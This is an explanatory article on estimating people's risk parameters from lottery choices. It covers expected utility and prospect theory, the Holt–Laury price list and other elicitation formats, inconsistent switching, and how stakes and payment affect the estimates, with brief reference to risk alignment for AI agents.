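# Measuring risk attitudes from lottery choices, and why the estimates are unreliable

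## What a risk parameter is

Economists and psychologists often measure a person's attitude to risk by offering choices between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible payoffs with stated probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The researcher fits a mathematical model to the person's choices to get a number, the risk parameter, that represents their attitude to risk. In many studies the choices are hypothetical, and the person knows they won't receive any winnings.

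Economists put estimates of risk attitudes into models of saving, investment and choice of occupation, and governments need them for whole populations when deciding how far a safety rule should go, according to the IZA World of Labor review *Measuring individual risk preferences*. Financial advisers have to match clients with investments, and the review reports that their industry relies mainly on hypothetical questionnaires. Pension funds have a similar problem on a larger scale, because somebody has to choose the mix of shares and bonds. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reproduces a menu of portfolios that the broker Charles Schwab published for American workplace pensions. By Schwab's figures, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio with 30% in shares, and to $892,028 in an aggressive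 one with 80%. The worst loss along the way would have been 14% in the conservative portfolio and 44% in the aggressive one.

Clatterbuck and colleagues are mainly interested in AI agents, software that acts for a user with little supervision. They imagine two diners who agree that a fashionable restaurant is more than twice as good as a dull one, and that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. One diner tries for the fashionable restaurant and the other books the dull one. An agent that makes dinner plans for both needs some measure of how their attitudes to risk differ.

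### A 50% chance of $100

The expected value of a lottery is its average payoff, calculated by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. A 50% chance of $100 has an expected value of $50. Economists call a person risk neutral if they care only about the average, and so find $50 for certain as good as this lottery. Most people would take the $50. They are risk averse, which means they prefer a sure amount to a lottery whose average payoff is the same or somewhat higher.

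We can see how risk averse they are by lowering the sure amount. At $45 some people switch to the lottery, at $30 many more do, and each person has some amount, called the certainty equivalent, at which the two options are equally good. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated it for 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford from their choices between this lottery and various sure amounts. The median was $36. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, here $14, and is the average income a person gives up to avoid the risk.

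The certainty equivalent of $36 involves no model, and it describes only how one person values one lottery. To use it to predict how that person would value a 10% chance of $500, or choose between two pension plans, a researcher needs a theory of how people value lotteries in general.

### Expected utility and r

Expected utility theory is the oldest of these theories still in wide use. It assigns each sum of money a utility, which measures how much the sum is worth to the person, and it values a lottery by averaging the utilities of the possible payoffs instead of the payoffs themselves. A person is risk averse if their utility rises more and more slowly as the sum grows. Going from nothing to $50 then adds more utility than going from $50 to $100, so the person prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

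Researchers then have to choose a shape for the utility function, and the usual choice is

U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

where x is the payoff and r is the risk parameter. An r of 0 makes utility proportional to money, which is risk neutrality; a positive r means risk aversion and a negative r means risk seeking. At r = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the natural logarithm of x takes its place.

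When r = 0.5, the function becomes twice the square root of x, so $100 has a utility of 20 and $0 has a utility of 0. The average is 10, which is the utility of a sure $25, so a person with r = 0.5 has a certainty equivalent of $25. For other values of r below 1, the same steps give $100 × 0.5^(1/(1−r)), which is about $37 when r = 0.3. The students' median of $36 corresponds to an r of about 0.32.

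Holt and Laury (2002) attached verbal labels to ranges of r in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. The table shows those labels next to the value of a 50% chance of $100.

| r | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium | Holt and Laury's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | $59 | −$9 | risk loving |
| 0 | $50 | $0 | risk neutral |
| 0.3 | $37 | $13 | slightly risk averse |
| 0.5 | $25 | $25 | risk averse |
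| 0.8 | $3 | $47 | very risk averse |
| 1 | $0 | $50 | highly risk averse |

The last row looks absurd, but it follows from the utility function. When r is 1 or more, the utility of $0 is minus infinity, so any sure payment, however small, beats any lottery that might pay nothing. Holt and Laury's top category, labeled "stay in bed", covers r above 1.37, but their lotteries never paid less than 10 cents, so this problem doesn't arise.

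The parameter r is called the coefficient of relative risk aversion. It is based on the economist John Pratt's measure of risk aversion at a given level of wealth, which *Another Type of Risk Aversion* (Zeckhauser and Keeler, 1970) restates as −U″/U′, or minus the second derivative of utility divided by the first. Multiplying by x gives the relative version. For the function above, U′ is x^(−r) and U″ is −r·x^(−r−1), so −x·U″/U′ equals r for every x. This means that a person's valuation scales with the prize. Someone who values a 50% chance of $100 at $25 must value a 50% chance of $10,000 at $2,500. Anyone who reports a single r assumes this scaling, whether or not the people in the study behave that way.

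The second assumption is about what x measures. Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, works through a lottery that pays $400 or $200 with equal chances. (Wakker uses r for the exponent, which is 1 − r here, so the values below are converted.) If x is the payoff alone, an r of 0.06 gives a certainty equivalent of $299 and a risk premium of $1. If x is total wealth and the same person already has $100,000, the outcomes of the same lottery are $100,400 and $100,200, and r has to be 20 to give the same premium. An r quoted without its definition of x is close to meaningless, and two published values are comparable only if both studies defined x in the same way.

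What r describes is also debatable. Under expected utility, it describes only the curvature of the utility function, and the theory has no separate term for a dislike of risk itself. Clatterbuck and colleagues think this hides a difference between people. They compare a diner who loves the fashionable restaurant but hates the uncertainty about getting a table with one who doesn't mind uncertainty but dislikes the food. Both book the dull restaurant, and a model that combines the two attitudes into one number could describe them identically. An assistant that later found a guaranteed table at the fashionable restaurant should book it for the first diner but not for the second.

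### Prospect theory

Expected utility has trouble with a person who buys both insurance and lottery tickets, because the insurance calls for a positive r and the tickets for a negative one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe what people actually choose, and extended it in their 1992 paper. The theory values a lottery by

V = Σ w(p) · v(x)

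that is, for each payoff x with probability p, a decision weight w(p) times a value v(x), summed over the payoffs. It differs from expected utility in what x is, in the shape of v and in the use of w.

In prospect theory, x is a gain or loss measured from a reference point, usually the person's present position. This settles Wakker's problem of whether to include the $100,000 but creates another, because the reference point is subjective and the wording of a question can shift it.

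The value function v is curved on both sides of the reference point, so that each further dollar matters less the further out it lies, and it is steeper for losses. Tversky and Kahneman fitted these functions, with median parameters across their 25 students:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

The 2.25 is the coefficient of loss aversion, which makes a loss weigh a little more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. To accept a 50% chance of losing $100, the median student required a 50% chance of winning $202. The full formula with the median parameters puts that required win at about $274. The medians were taken one parameter at a time, so together they need not describe any one person.

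Probability weighting is the remaining part. In place of the stated probability p the theory uses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, w(p) would equal p. At 0.61 the curve overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones, and it is steepest near the two ends, so that going from a 90% chance to certainty counts for more than going from 30% to 40%.

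In prospect theory, a 50% chance of $100 gets a weight w(0.5) of 0.42, so its certainty equivalent is the amount whose value is 0.42 times the value of $100. That amount is about $37, close to the students' $36. Expected utility with r = 0.3 also gave $37, but for a different reason. In prospect theory, the curve of v alone would lower the certainty equivalent only from $50 to about $45, and underweighting the probability lowers it further to $37.

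Separating expected utility from prospect theory takes a second answer. For a 5% chance of $100, expected utility with r = 0.3 predicts a value of $1.38. Prospect theory predicts about $10, because w(0.05) is 0.13. The median student valued the lottery at $14, nearly three times its expected value of $5.

If a person follows prospect theory exactly, with the median parameters and no mistakes, a researcher who assumes expected utility will estimate r = 0.30 from the 50% lottery and r = −0.30 from the 5% lottery. The second estimate classifies the same person as risk seeking. So when an estimate changes from one question to the next, the cause may be the wrong model as easily as an unstable risk attitude.

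When a lottery has more than two payoffs, the 1992 version assigns weights by rank, so that a lottery that is better on every count is never valued less. In a lottery that pays $100 or $50 with equal chances, the better payoff gets a weight of w(0.5), or 0.42, and the worse one gets the remaining 0.58. The certainty equivalent is about $71, which is also the median student's answer.

Each of these models also needs a term for errors in choice, because people sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. Without that term, a single mistaken choice would refute the model. Tversky and Kahneman called individual choices "quite noisy".

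### Reliability, validity and the claim against lotteries

A risk parameter's usefulness depends partly on its reliability, which is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by repeating six of their lotteries in a different session. The correlation between the two sets of certainty equivalents averaged 0.55, where 1 would mean that the sessions agreed perfectly about which students valued a lottery more highly than others did.

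A measure is valid to the extent that it captures what it is meant to capture, here an attitude to risk. A reliable measure is not necessarily valid. A bored participant who always ticks the left-hand option will give the same answers next month, so their estimated r will be stable but have nothing to do with risk. Low reliability does limit validity, because an estimate that varies widely between sessions cannot track anything stable. One way to check validity is to test whether r predicts behaviour that should depend on risk attitude, such as buying insurance or holding shares.

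Clatterbuck and colleagues maintain that hypothetical lotteries do badly on both. They describe the resulting parameters as "overly sensitive to scale, probability level, a variety of confounders and context", and they expect an AI agent built on such data to act in ways that its user would reject. Researchers can test this by checking whether a person's r, if it is 0.3 for a 50% chance of $100, stays near 0.3 when the prize is $10,000, when the chance is 10%, and when the question is worded or laid out differently. Some movement is tolerable, and prospect theory predicts it for probabilities. Clatterbuck and colleagues claim that the movement is large enough to spoil predictions about the person's next decision.

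Kahneman and Tversky defended the use of imaginary money in 1979. They argued that laboratory gambles for real money are contrived, involve small sums and repeat very similar problems many times, so hypothetical questions are by default the simplest way to study a wide range of choices. They admitted that this method assumes that "people often know how they would behave in actual situations of choice" and that people have no special reason to hide their preferences.

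The assumption that people do not hide their preferences is fairly safe for lotteries. IZA World of Labor notes that people have an obvious motive to overstate their generosity when nothing is at stake, but that a motive to misstate their attitude to risk is less clear, although men do take greater risks when attractive women are watching. The assumption that people know their own preferences is harder to accept. A student who has never stood to win several hundred dollars on the throw of a die may not know what he or she would do. Holt and Laury quoted the 1979 passage and tested it by giving many of their subjects the same high-payoff lotteries twice, first hypothetically and then for cash.

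## Choosing a question format and turning answers into a number

Holt and Laury needed a set of questions that they could repeat at different payoff levels, so they wrote a price list, an ordered table of choices between two options. The row where a person switches from one option to the other gives the estimate of their risk attitude. According to *A theoretical and experimental appraisal of four risk elicitation methods* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2015), their list is now the most popular way to measure risk attitudes in economics. Several other formats take less time or need less arithmetic from the respondent.

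### The Holt–Laury list

Each of the ten rows offers a safer option A and a riskier option B. The payoffs are the same in every row, but the chance of the higher payoff rises from row to row. Holt and Laury explained the chances as throws of a ten-sided die. Participants marked A or B in every row, knowing that one row, drawn at random, would be played for money. They did not see the last two columns below.

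| Row | Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A minus B | r at which A and B are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% $2.00, 90% $1.60 | 10% $3.85, 90% $0.10 | $1.17 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% $2.00, 80% $1.60 | 20% $3.85, 80% $0.10 | $0.83 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% $2.00, 70% $1.60 | 30% $3.85, 70% $0.10 | $0.50 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% $2.00, 60% $1.60 | 40% $3.85, 60% $0.10 | $0.16 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% $2.00, 50% $1.60 | 50% $3.85, 50% $0.10 | −$0.18 | 0.15 |
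| 6 | 60% $2.00, 40% $1.60 | 60% $3.85, 40% $0.10 | −$0.51 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% $2.00, 30% $1.60 | 70% $3.85, 30% $0.10 | −$0.85 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% $2.00, 20% $1.60 | 80% $3.85, 20% $0.10 | −$1.18 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 90% $2.00, 10% $1.60 | 90% $3.85, 10% $0.10 | −$1.52 | 1.37 |
| 10 | $2.00 for certain | $3.85 for certain | −$1.85 | none |

Only an extreme risk seeker takes B in row 1. In row 10 everyone should take B, because it pays $3.85 for certain and A pays $2.00 for certain. A risk-neutral person chooses A four times and then switches to B, and a more risk-averse person switches later.

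Suppose that a respondent chooses A in rows 1 to 5 and B in rows 6 to 10, which makes five safe choices. Under expected utility, the choice of A in row 5 means that

0.5·U(2.00) + 0.5·U(1.60) ≥ 0.5·U(3.85) + 0.5·U(0.10)

and the choice of B in row 6 means that

0.6·U(2.00) + 0.4·U(1.60) ≤ 0.6·U(3.85) + 0.4·U(0.10).

With U(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), the researcher finds the r that turns each inequality into an equation. Neither equation has a neat solution, so a computer solves them by trial. At r = 0.15, the row 5 payoffs raised to the power 0.85 average 1.65 for A and 1.64 for B, which are equal to within rounding. At r = 0.41, the row 6 payoffs raised to the power 0.59 average 1.43 for both. A person with an r below 0.15 would have taken B in row 5, and a person with an r above 0.41 would have taken A in row 6, so the respondent's r lies between 0.15 and 0.41.

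The ten answers can't narrow the interval any further. For a 50% chance of $100, it covers certainty equivalents from about $31 to $44. Researchers who need a single number often take the midpoint, here 0.28. The intervals also sort people coarsely, since about three quarters of Holt and Laury's participants made four, five or six safe choices when the payoffs were small. Adding one more question, with a 55% chance of the higher payoff, would split the respondent's interval at about 0.28.

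Everything else in the estimate comes from the researcher's assumptions. The equations count only the payoffs as x. If the respondent also counts $100 of savings, the same five safe choices put r between about 10 and 30. The equations also use the stated probabilities unchanged, so any probability weighting by the respondent changes r. Someone who follows prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters makes six safe choices, which gives an r between 0.41 and 0.68, although the curvature of that person's value function alone would produce only four. Finally, the equations assume that none of the ten answers is a mistake.

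### Four other formats

One type of list compares a fixed lottery with a sure payment that changes from row to row. IZA World of Labor uses the example of a 50% chance of $100 against $10, $20, $30, $40 and so on. A respondent who prefers the lottery to $30 but prefers $40 to the lottery has a certainty equivalent between $30 and $40, which under expected utility puts r between 0.24 and 0.42. Only one number changes, so respondents have less to keep track of than in the Holt–Laury list. Crosetto's (2025) lecture *Eliciting risk attitudes* suggests that this makes the list easier to understand. The drawback is that every row contains a sure amount, and people may give certainty more weight than expected utility allows.

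Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman shortened the task to a single choice, in which respondents pick one lottery from a menu of five. Each lottery has two equally likely payoffs. *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes* (Filippin and Crosetto, 2016) reprints the original menu. The r intervals come from the same kind of equation as before.

| Lottery | Payoffs, 50% each | Average | r of a person who picks it |
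|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16 or $16 | $16 | above 2 |
| 2 | $24 or $12 | $18 | 0.67 to 2 |
| 3 | $32 or $8 | $20 | 0.38 to 0.67 |
| 4 | $40 or $4 | $22 | 0.20 to 0.38 |
| 5 | $48 or $0 | $24 | below 0.20 |

The menu takes a minute, and anyone who understands a coin toss can answer it, but it sorts people into only five categories. The last category combines the slightly risk averse, the risk neutral and the risk seeking. A later version adds a sixth lottery with the same average payoff as the fifth and a wider spread, which only risk seekers should prefer. Because every probability in the menu is 50%, choices from it give no information about probability weighting. The prospect-theory follower who made six safe choices on the Holt–Laury list would pick lottery 4 here, which gives an r of only 0.20 to 0.38.

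Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters asked people to divide a sum of money. In Crosetto and Filippin's version, the respondent has €4, keeps part of it and invests the rest in an asset that returns 2.5 times the investment with a 50% chance and otherwise nothing. Someone who invests k euros ends up with either 4 − k or 4 + 1.5k. If k is the amount that maximizes expected utility, then

r = ln 1.5 / ln[(4 + 1.5k) / (4 − k)]

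so the researcher can read r off a single answer without any interval. Investing half the money implies an r of 0.32. But the formula is very uneven. Investing 90% implies 0.13, so a large difference in behaviour corresponds to a small difference in r, while at the cautious end investing 10% implies 1.65 and investing 1% implies about 16. Each euro invested returns €1.25 on average, so a risk-neutral person invests everything, and so does a risk seeker. IZA World of Labor counts the investment setting as an advantage, since it is more natural for respondents and probably closer to how they actually invest.

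In the remaining format, the respondent picks one of two lotteries and then goes on to an unrelated pair, usually for dozens of rounds. Each answer gives only one inequality. For example, a person who takes a 25% chance of $100 over a sure $15 has an r below 0.27 if expected utility holds. The answers to many pairs usually conflict, so the researcher can't read r off directly and has to estimate it. For each candidate value of r, a model with an error term gives the probability of every answer the person gave, and the researcher keeps the value that makes the full set of answers most likely. This format takes more of the respondent's time and more statistics than any of the others. Its advantage is that the researcher can vary payoffs and probabilities independently, and so can estimate the curvature of utility separately from probability weighting. Hey, Morone and Schmidt, in *Noise and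 Bias in Eliciting Preferences*, compared separate pairs with certainty equivalents and with buying and selling prices. They argue that formats differ both in how noisy the answers are and in how far they lean in one direction, so a researcher has to weigh these two faults against each other.

### People who switch back and forth

In the first Holt–Laury task, 28 of the 212 participants went back from B to A at least once. No value of r fits such answers. For example, if someone chooses A in rows 1 to 4, B in row 5, A in row 6 and B from row 7 on, the choice in row 5 implies an r below 0.15 and the choice in row 6 implies an r above 0.41.

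Holt and Laury kept these people and counted their safe choices. The person above has five, and so gets the same interval as the consistent respondent. Holt and Laury justified this by noting that most people who switched back had a clear dividing point, with a few stray choices on either side. Crosetto and Filippin consider the count unsound. They accept two other ways of keeping the data: fitting a model with an error term, or using only the bounds that the answers support. For this person, the last A before any B (row 4) and the first B after the last A (row 7) give an r between −0.15 and 0.68. That interval is more than three times as wide as the one from counting, and fairly reflects the researcher's uncertainty.

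Many researchers drop the inconsistent participants. In Holt and Laury's data, this changed the results little. The average number of safe choices rose in some treatments, typically by less than 0.2. In the model they fitted, which also lets risk aversion rise with the stakes, r rose from 0.27 to 0.29 and the noise parameter fell from 0.134 to 0.110.

The losses are larger in other studies, and they differ between groups. Filippin and Crosetto collected the data of 54 published studies that had used the list. Among the 6,179 people in the studies that recorded inconsistency, 1,071 (17%) had switched back and forth or had chosen the sure $2.00 over the sure $3.85. The share was 19% for women and 16% for men, so dropping these people tilts a sample towards men. Grüner (2017), in *Correlates of Multiple Switching in the Holt and Laury Procedure*, found that economics students and people who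 describe themselves as risk averse violate expected utility less often. Dropping the violators therefore leaves a sample that describes itself as more risk averse than the one recruited. Education matters even more. Crosetto and Filippin report that when Gary Charness and Angelino Viceisza gave the list to farmers in rural Senegal, more than 70% of the answers were inconsistent, so dropping them would have removed most of the data.

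It is better to prevent multiple switching. Bruner (2007), in *Multiple Switching Behavior in Multiple Price Lists*, tested the idea that people switch back because they are indifferent between the options. If so, changing the instructions should make no difference. Bruner gave students two lists of lotteries against a sure $5. In one, the chance of winning $10 rose from row to row, and in the other, the prize of a 50% lottery did. Before the written instructions, some students heard a short script stressing that only one decision would determine their earnings and that a single mistake could be costly. Multiple switching was 13.3% without the script and 2.3% with it on the first list, and 25.8% and 6.7% on the second. The groups were small (31 students without the script and 45 with it), so the difference was four people against one on the first list and eight against three on the second.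 Still, multiple switching was lower with the script on both lists, and the script is easy to add. Yu, Zhang and Zuo (2021), in *Multiple Switching and Data Quality in the Multiple Price List*, also treat multiple switching as a misunderstanding of the list, and they offer a nudge that reduces it.

Some experimenters let participants choose only a switching row, which makes inconsistent answers impossible but leaves confused participants in the data with no way to identify them. The menu and the investment task have the same problem because each person gives only one answer. In Crosetto and Filippin's experiment with German students, 20 of the 88 people who took the Holt–Laury list were inconsistent, yet those who took it did not rate it as significantly harder than the menu or the investment task. A sensible routine is to read out a script like Bruner's, keep everyone in the main analysis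 with an error term in the model, and also report the results with inconsistent participants excluded.

### The same person in different formats

Crosetto and Filippin used a simulation to measure how much formats disagree because of their construction alone. They created 100,000 virtual people who follow expected utility, with r normally distributed with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Each took the Holt–Laury list, the five-lottery menu, the investment task and Crosetto and Filippin's own bomb task. In the bomb task, a person decides how many of 100 boxes to collect, at 20 cents each, knowing that one box holds a bomb that wipes out the earnings. Someone with an r of 0.2 maximizes expected utility by collecting about 44 boxes.

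The researchers then estimated r from the answers, using the correct utility function. In some runs the virtual people answered exactly according to their r. In others, a random error shifted each person's r before they chose, or a tenth of the people answered at random. The table gives the average estimate in each case, where a perfect format would give 0.20. (Crosetto and Filippin report the exponent, 1 − r, so the figures here are 1 minus theirs.)

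| Format | No error | Moderate error | Large error | 10% answer at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holt–Laury list | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Eckel–Grossman menu | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Gneezy–Potters investment | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Bomb task | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.12 |

With large errors, the shape of the menu makes this population look more than twice as risk averse as it is. Suppose a person's r is 0.2 and errors move it to 0.8 on one occasion and −0.4 on another. The first error leads the person to choose lottery 2, which Crosetto and Filippin score at the middle of its interval, about 1.33. The second leads to lottery 5, which they score as 0 because the menu can't measure risk seeking. The errors cancel, but the two scores average about 0.67 rather than 0.2. The investment task has the same problem. The bomb task distorts scores at the other end of the scale.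 Someone who collects 90 boxes gets an r of −8, so a few careless people can make the average risk seeking.

The Holt–Laury list does well because its intervals are nearly equal in width, so errors in either direction cancel. The simulation also gives it an advantage because no virtual person could switch back and forth, whereas in real data researchers lose a sixth of the sample or more to such switching. Even with an accurate average, many people's estimated r was far from their true r when errors were large, because the standard deviation of the list's estimates was 0.63, about twice the true 0.30.

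Real students' estimates differed between formats by more than the simulation predicts. Crosetto and Filippin gave each of 350 students in Jena one of the four tasks. The groups gave similar answers when asked directly about their willingness to take risks, but their median r was 0.25 in the investment task, 0.34 in the bomb task, 0.55 on the Holt–Laury list and 0.93 on the menu. Part of the gap comes from the menu's riskless lottery. About 14% of the students who saw the menu chose that lottery, which requires an r above 2, while none of the virtual people did unless they were answering at random. Crosetto and Filippin suspect that a sure option changes how people judge the others, perhaps because it becomes a reference point and lower payoffs then feel like losses. If so, the formats bring out different preferences as well as measuring them with different accuracy, and correcting for their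 construction would not make the estimates agree.

Which format to use depends on what the number is for. Crosetto (2025) advises that researchers who only want to control for risk attitude in a study of something else should probably just ask people about it, and that those who need a parameter should use a task with little bias, such as the Holt–Laury list or the bomb task. Crosetto helped invent the bomb task, and the case for the list rests mainly on educated respondents. According to IZA World of Labor, the menu's coarse categories may sort people who struggle with probabilities more accurately than a fine list that they misread. A pension fund surveying its members is more likely to face this problem than a university laboratory is. But the fund also needs to tell cautious members apart, and the menu has only two categories above an r of 0.67.

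## Setting the stakes and deciding whether to pay them

After choosing a question format, a pension fund has to set the amounts. Its members face decisions worth tens of thousands of dollars, and no fund can afford to pay out lotteries of that size. It can ask about small sums and pay them, or ask about large sums and pay nothing. The first option works only if people have the same r at every scale, and the second only if they know how they would choose with real money.

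A price list makes the first condition easy to test. If a person's r is constant, multiplying all the payoffs by the same number multiplies their valuations by that number too, so they switch in the same row whether the top prize is $3.85 or $346.50. Holt and Laury tested this by multiplying all the payoffs on their list by 20, 50 and 90.

### The same list at 20, 50 and 90 times the payoffs

The 212 participants came from three American universities, and most of them went through the ten rows four times, first with the base payoffs for cash, then with high payoffs but no payment, then with the same high payoffs for cash, and finally with the base payoffs for cash again. At 20 times the base, option A paid $40 or $32 and option B paid $77 or $2. At 90 times, A paid $180 or $144 and B paid $346.50 or $9. To keep early winnings from affecting the high-stakes choices, the experimenters let people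 play for the high payoffs only if they first gave up what they had won in the opening round, which everyone agreed to do.

The table shows the average number of safe choices, where a risk-neutral person makes four.

| Scale of the high payoffs | People | Base payoffs, first time | High payoffs, unpaid | High payoffs, paid | Base payoffs, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 175 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
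| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

With real money, people made more safe choices on average each time the stakes rose. More safe choices imply a higher r, between 0.15 and 0.41 for five and between 0.68 and 0.97 for seven. Of the 150 people who played for 20 times the base payoffs, 84 made more safe choices than before and 20 made fewer. At 90 times, six of the 18 people avoided any chance of the $9 payoff by taking option B only in the last row, where it paid $346.50 for certain.

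Raising the stakes did not have a comparable effect when the choices were unpaid. The averages in the unpaid column are about the same as those for a few dollars in cash. Among the 93 people who made choices at 20 times the base stakes both with and without payment, 44 were more cautious when the money was real, 42 made the same number of safe choices and 7 were less cautious. The unpaid answers were also a little more erratic, and one person took a hypothetical $40 for certain over a hypothetical $77 for certain. Holt and Laury concluded that people asked about large imaginary sums underestimate how far they would go to avoid risk, which contradicts the assumption that Kahneman and Tversky made in 1979.

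This experiment provides little evidence at the highest stakes. The sessions at 50 and 90 times the base stakes had only 19 and 18 people because each participant earned $131 or $226 on average. Many more people took part at 20 times the base.

### Did the order of the tasks cause the effect?

Every participant who played for high stakes had already filled in the same list at the base payoffs. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) objected in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: Comment* that the extra caution could therefore come from practice with the task as well as from the size of the prizes. They argued that returning to the base payoffs at the end did not rule this out, because people may repeat their first answers to seem consistent.

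Harrison and colleagues ran the experiment again with 178 participants at the University of South Carolina and 10 times the base payoffs. One group of 123 did the base list and then the scaled-up list, both for cash. The other 55 did only the scaled-up list. Assuming a constant r within each task, Harrison and colleagues estimated an average r of 0.37 at the base payoffs, 0.74 at 10 times for people who had done the base list first, and 0.57 at 10 times for people who had not. So r rose by 0.37 for people who did both lists, with 0.20 of the rise due to the stakes and 0.17 to the order. They still found that risk aversion rises with the stakes, but correcting for order cut the increase by nearly half.

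Holt and Laury replied with new data from 216 students at the University of Virginia. One group did the base list and then the same list with payoffs 20 times as large, as before. Four other groups each saw a single list, so that no earlier task could influence them. The table shows the two sets of results, again as average numbers of safe choices.

| Experiment | Participants | Base payoffs | Scaled-up payoffs |
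|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and colleagues | same people, paid | 5.3 | 6.4 (10 times) |
| | separate group, paid | – | 6.0 (10 times) |
| Holt and Laury, 2005 | same people, paid | 6.1 | 7.1 (20 times) |
| | separate groups, paid | 5.7 | 6.7 (20 times) |
| | separate groups, unpaid | 5.6 | 5.7 (20 times) |

The order still seems to matter somewhat in Virginia, where people who had practised made 7.1 safe choices on average at the high payoffs, compared with 6.7 for those who had not. With 48 people in each group, though, one statistical test gives a p-value of 0.09 for that gap and another gives 0.18. Raising the stakes has a clearer effect. It adds one safe choice whether or not the same people do both lists, and the effect disappears when the money is imaginary. A researcher can eliminate the order problem at no extra cost by giving each person one list or by shuffling the small and large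 lotteries together.

### Paid and unpaid answers at ordinary stakes

The last two rows of the table also show that payment made almost no difference at the base payoffs, where the averages were 5.7 and 5.6. Two larger, later studies examined the effect of payment at the stakes most experiments use.

Brañas-Garza, Estepa-Mohedano and colleagues (2021), in *To pay or not to pay*, used a shortened list with only five of the Holt–Laury probabilities (10%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%). They randomly assigned people to one of three conditions, in which they paid everyone, one person in ten or nobody. The participants were 179 students in Seville and parents of young children interviewed at home, 360 in villages in northern Nigeria and 360 in a Honduran town. The top prize was €10 in Seville and 200 naira, or about 50 US cents, in Nigeria. The average numbers of safe choices, out of five, were as follows.

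| Place | Everyone paid | One in ten paid | Nobody paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 2.85 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| Nigeria | 3.08 | 2.86 | 3.09 |
| Honduras | 2.00 | 1.94 | 2.14 |

The differences between paying everyone and paying nobody are small and go in different directions. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, so Brañas-Garza and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a stated size. They set that size at one safe choice, the gap Holt and Laury found at 20 times the base, and the data ruled out a gap that large in all three countries. That is a wide margin on a list with five rows. A stricter margin of half a choice gave the same result in Spain and Nigeria but was inconclusive in Honduras.

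Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments*, tested more formats on a more varied group of people. They recruited 821 private investors from a German bank, 244 professional investors and 415 students in Innsbruck. Each person did four tasks: the Holt–Laury list, the Eckel–Grossman menu, the Gneezy–Potters investment, and a staircase that estimates a certainty equivalent in four steps. In one condition people received only a flat fee, and in the other they also received their winnings from one randomly chosen task. Paying winnings made no significant difference in ten of the twelve comparisons (four tasks for each of three groups). Six months later, 213 of the students returned and did the tasks under the other condition. They gave similar answers with and without payment in all four tasks. Tripling the flat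 fee made no difference, and payment did not reduce the number of people who switched back and forth on the Holt–Laury list.

Both exceptions came from the Holt–Laury list, where students and professional investors were more cautious when they played for money. The difference was 0.27 of a standard deviation in each group, or between 0.4 and 0.5 of a row.

Most of the apparent disagreement between these results and Holt and Laury's disappears when the gaps between paid and unpaid answers are ordered by payoff size. On the full ten-row list, the gap was 0.1 of a safe choice at the base payoffs in Virginia. It was 0.4 for the Innsbruck students, whose payoffs were about 3 times the base, and 0.5 for the professional investors, whose payoffs were 12 times the base. In Holt and Laury's experiments, it was 1.0 at 20 times the base, both times they tested it, and then 1.7 and 1.9 at 50 and 90 times.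 The private investors do not fit this pattern, because they saw the same sums as the professionals and showed no significant gap. The studies also differ in country, currency and procedure. Still, the series suggests that payment matters little at a few dollars and substantially at a hundred. Hackethal and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for high stakes.

This pattern suggests that people answer unpaid questions about $77 much as they answer paid questions about $3.85. If so, researchers can estimate r for small sums without paying participants, but unpaid questions will underestimate it by roughly 0.3 at 20 times the base, since one safe choice in that part of the list changes the estimate by 0.26 to 0.29.

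However, Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite two studies, a 2002 experiment by Anton Kühberger and others and a study of Canadian tree planters, in which hypothetical choices matched real ones for both large and small payoffs. Hypothetical answers can also change with the stakes. The economist Harry Markowitz argued in 1952 that most people would prefer a 10% chance of $10 to a sure $1, while few would turn down a sure $1 million for a 10% chance of $10 million. *Accommodating stake effects under prospect theory* (Bouchouicha and Vieider, 2017) reports two experiments. In the second, all the choices were hypothetical and the sums were far larger than the experimenters could have paid, and risk aversion still rose with the stakes. Unpaid questions can therefore show the direction of the effect, at least when the sums are very large. Whether they measure its size accurately is unknown, because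 nobody can run the paid version for comparison.

### Paying for large stakes on a small budget

Researchers can stretch a budget by promising large prizes and paying only some of the participants, but this may change the choices people make. In the middle column of the Brañas-Garza table, people with a one in ten chance of payment made the fewest safe choices in every country, although the difference was significant only in Spain. Brañas-Garza and colleagues suspect that people confuse the lottery that decides who gets paid with the lottery they are choosing. Researchers who pay only a fraction of the sample should therefore expect riskier choices, with perhaps half a safe choice fewer on average in a group like the Spanish students.

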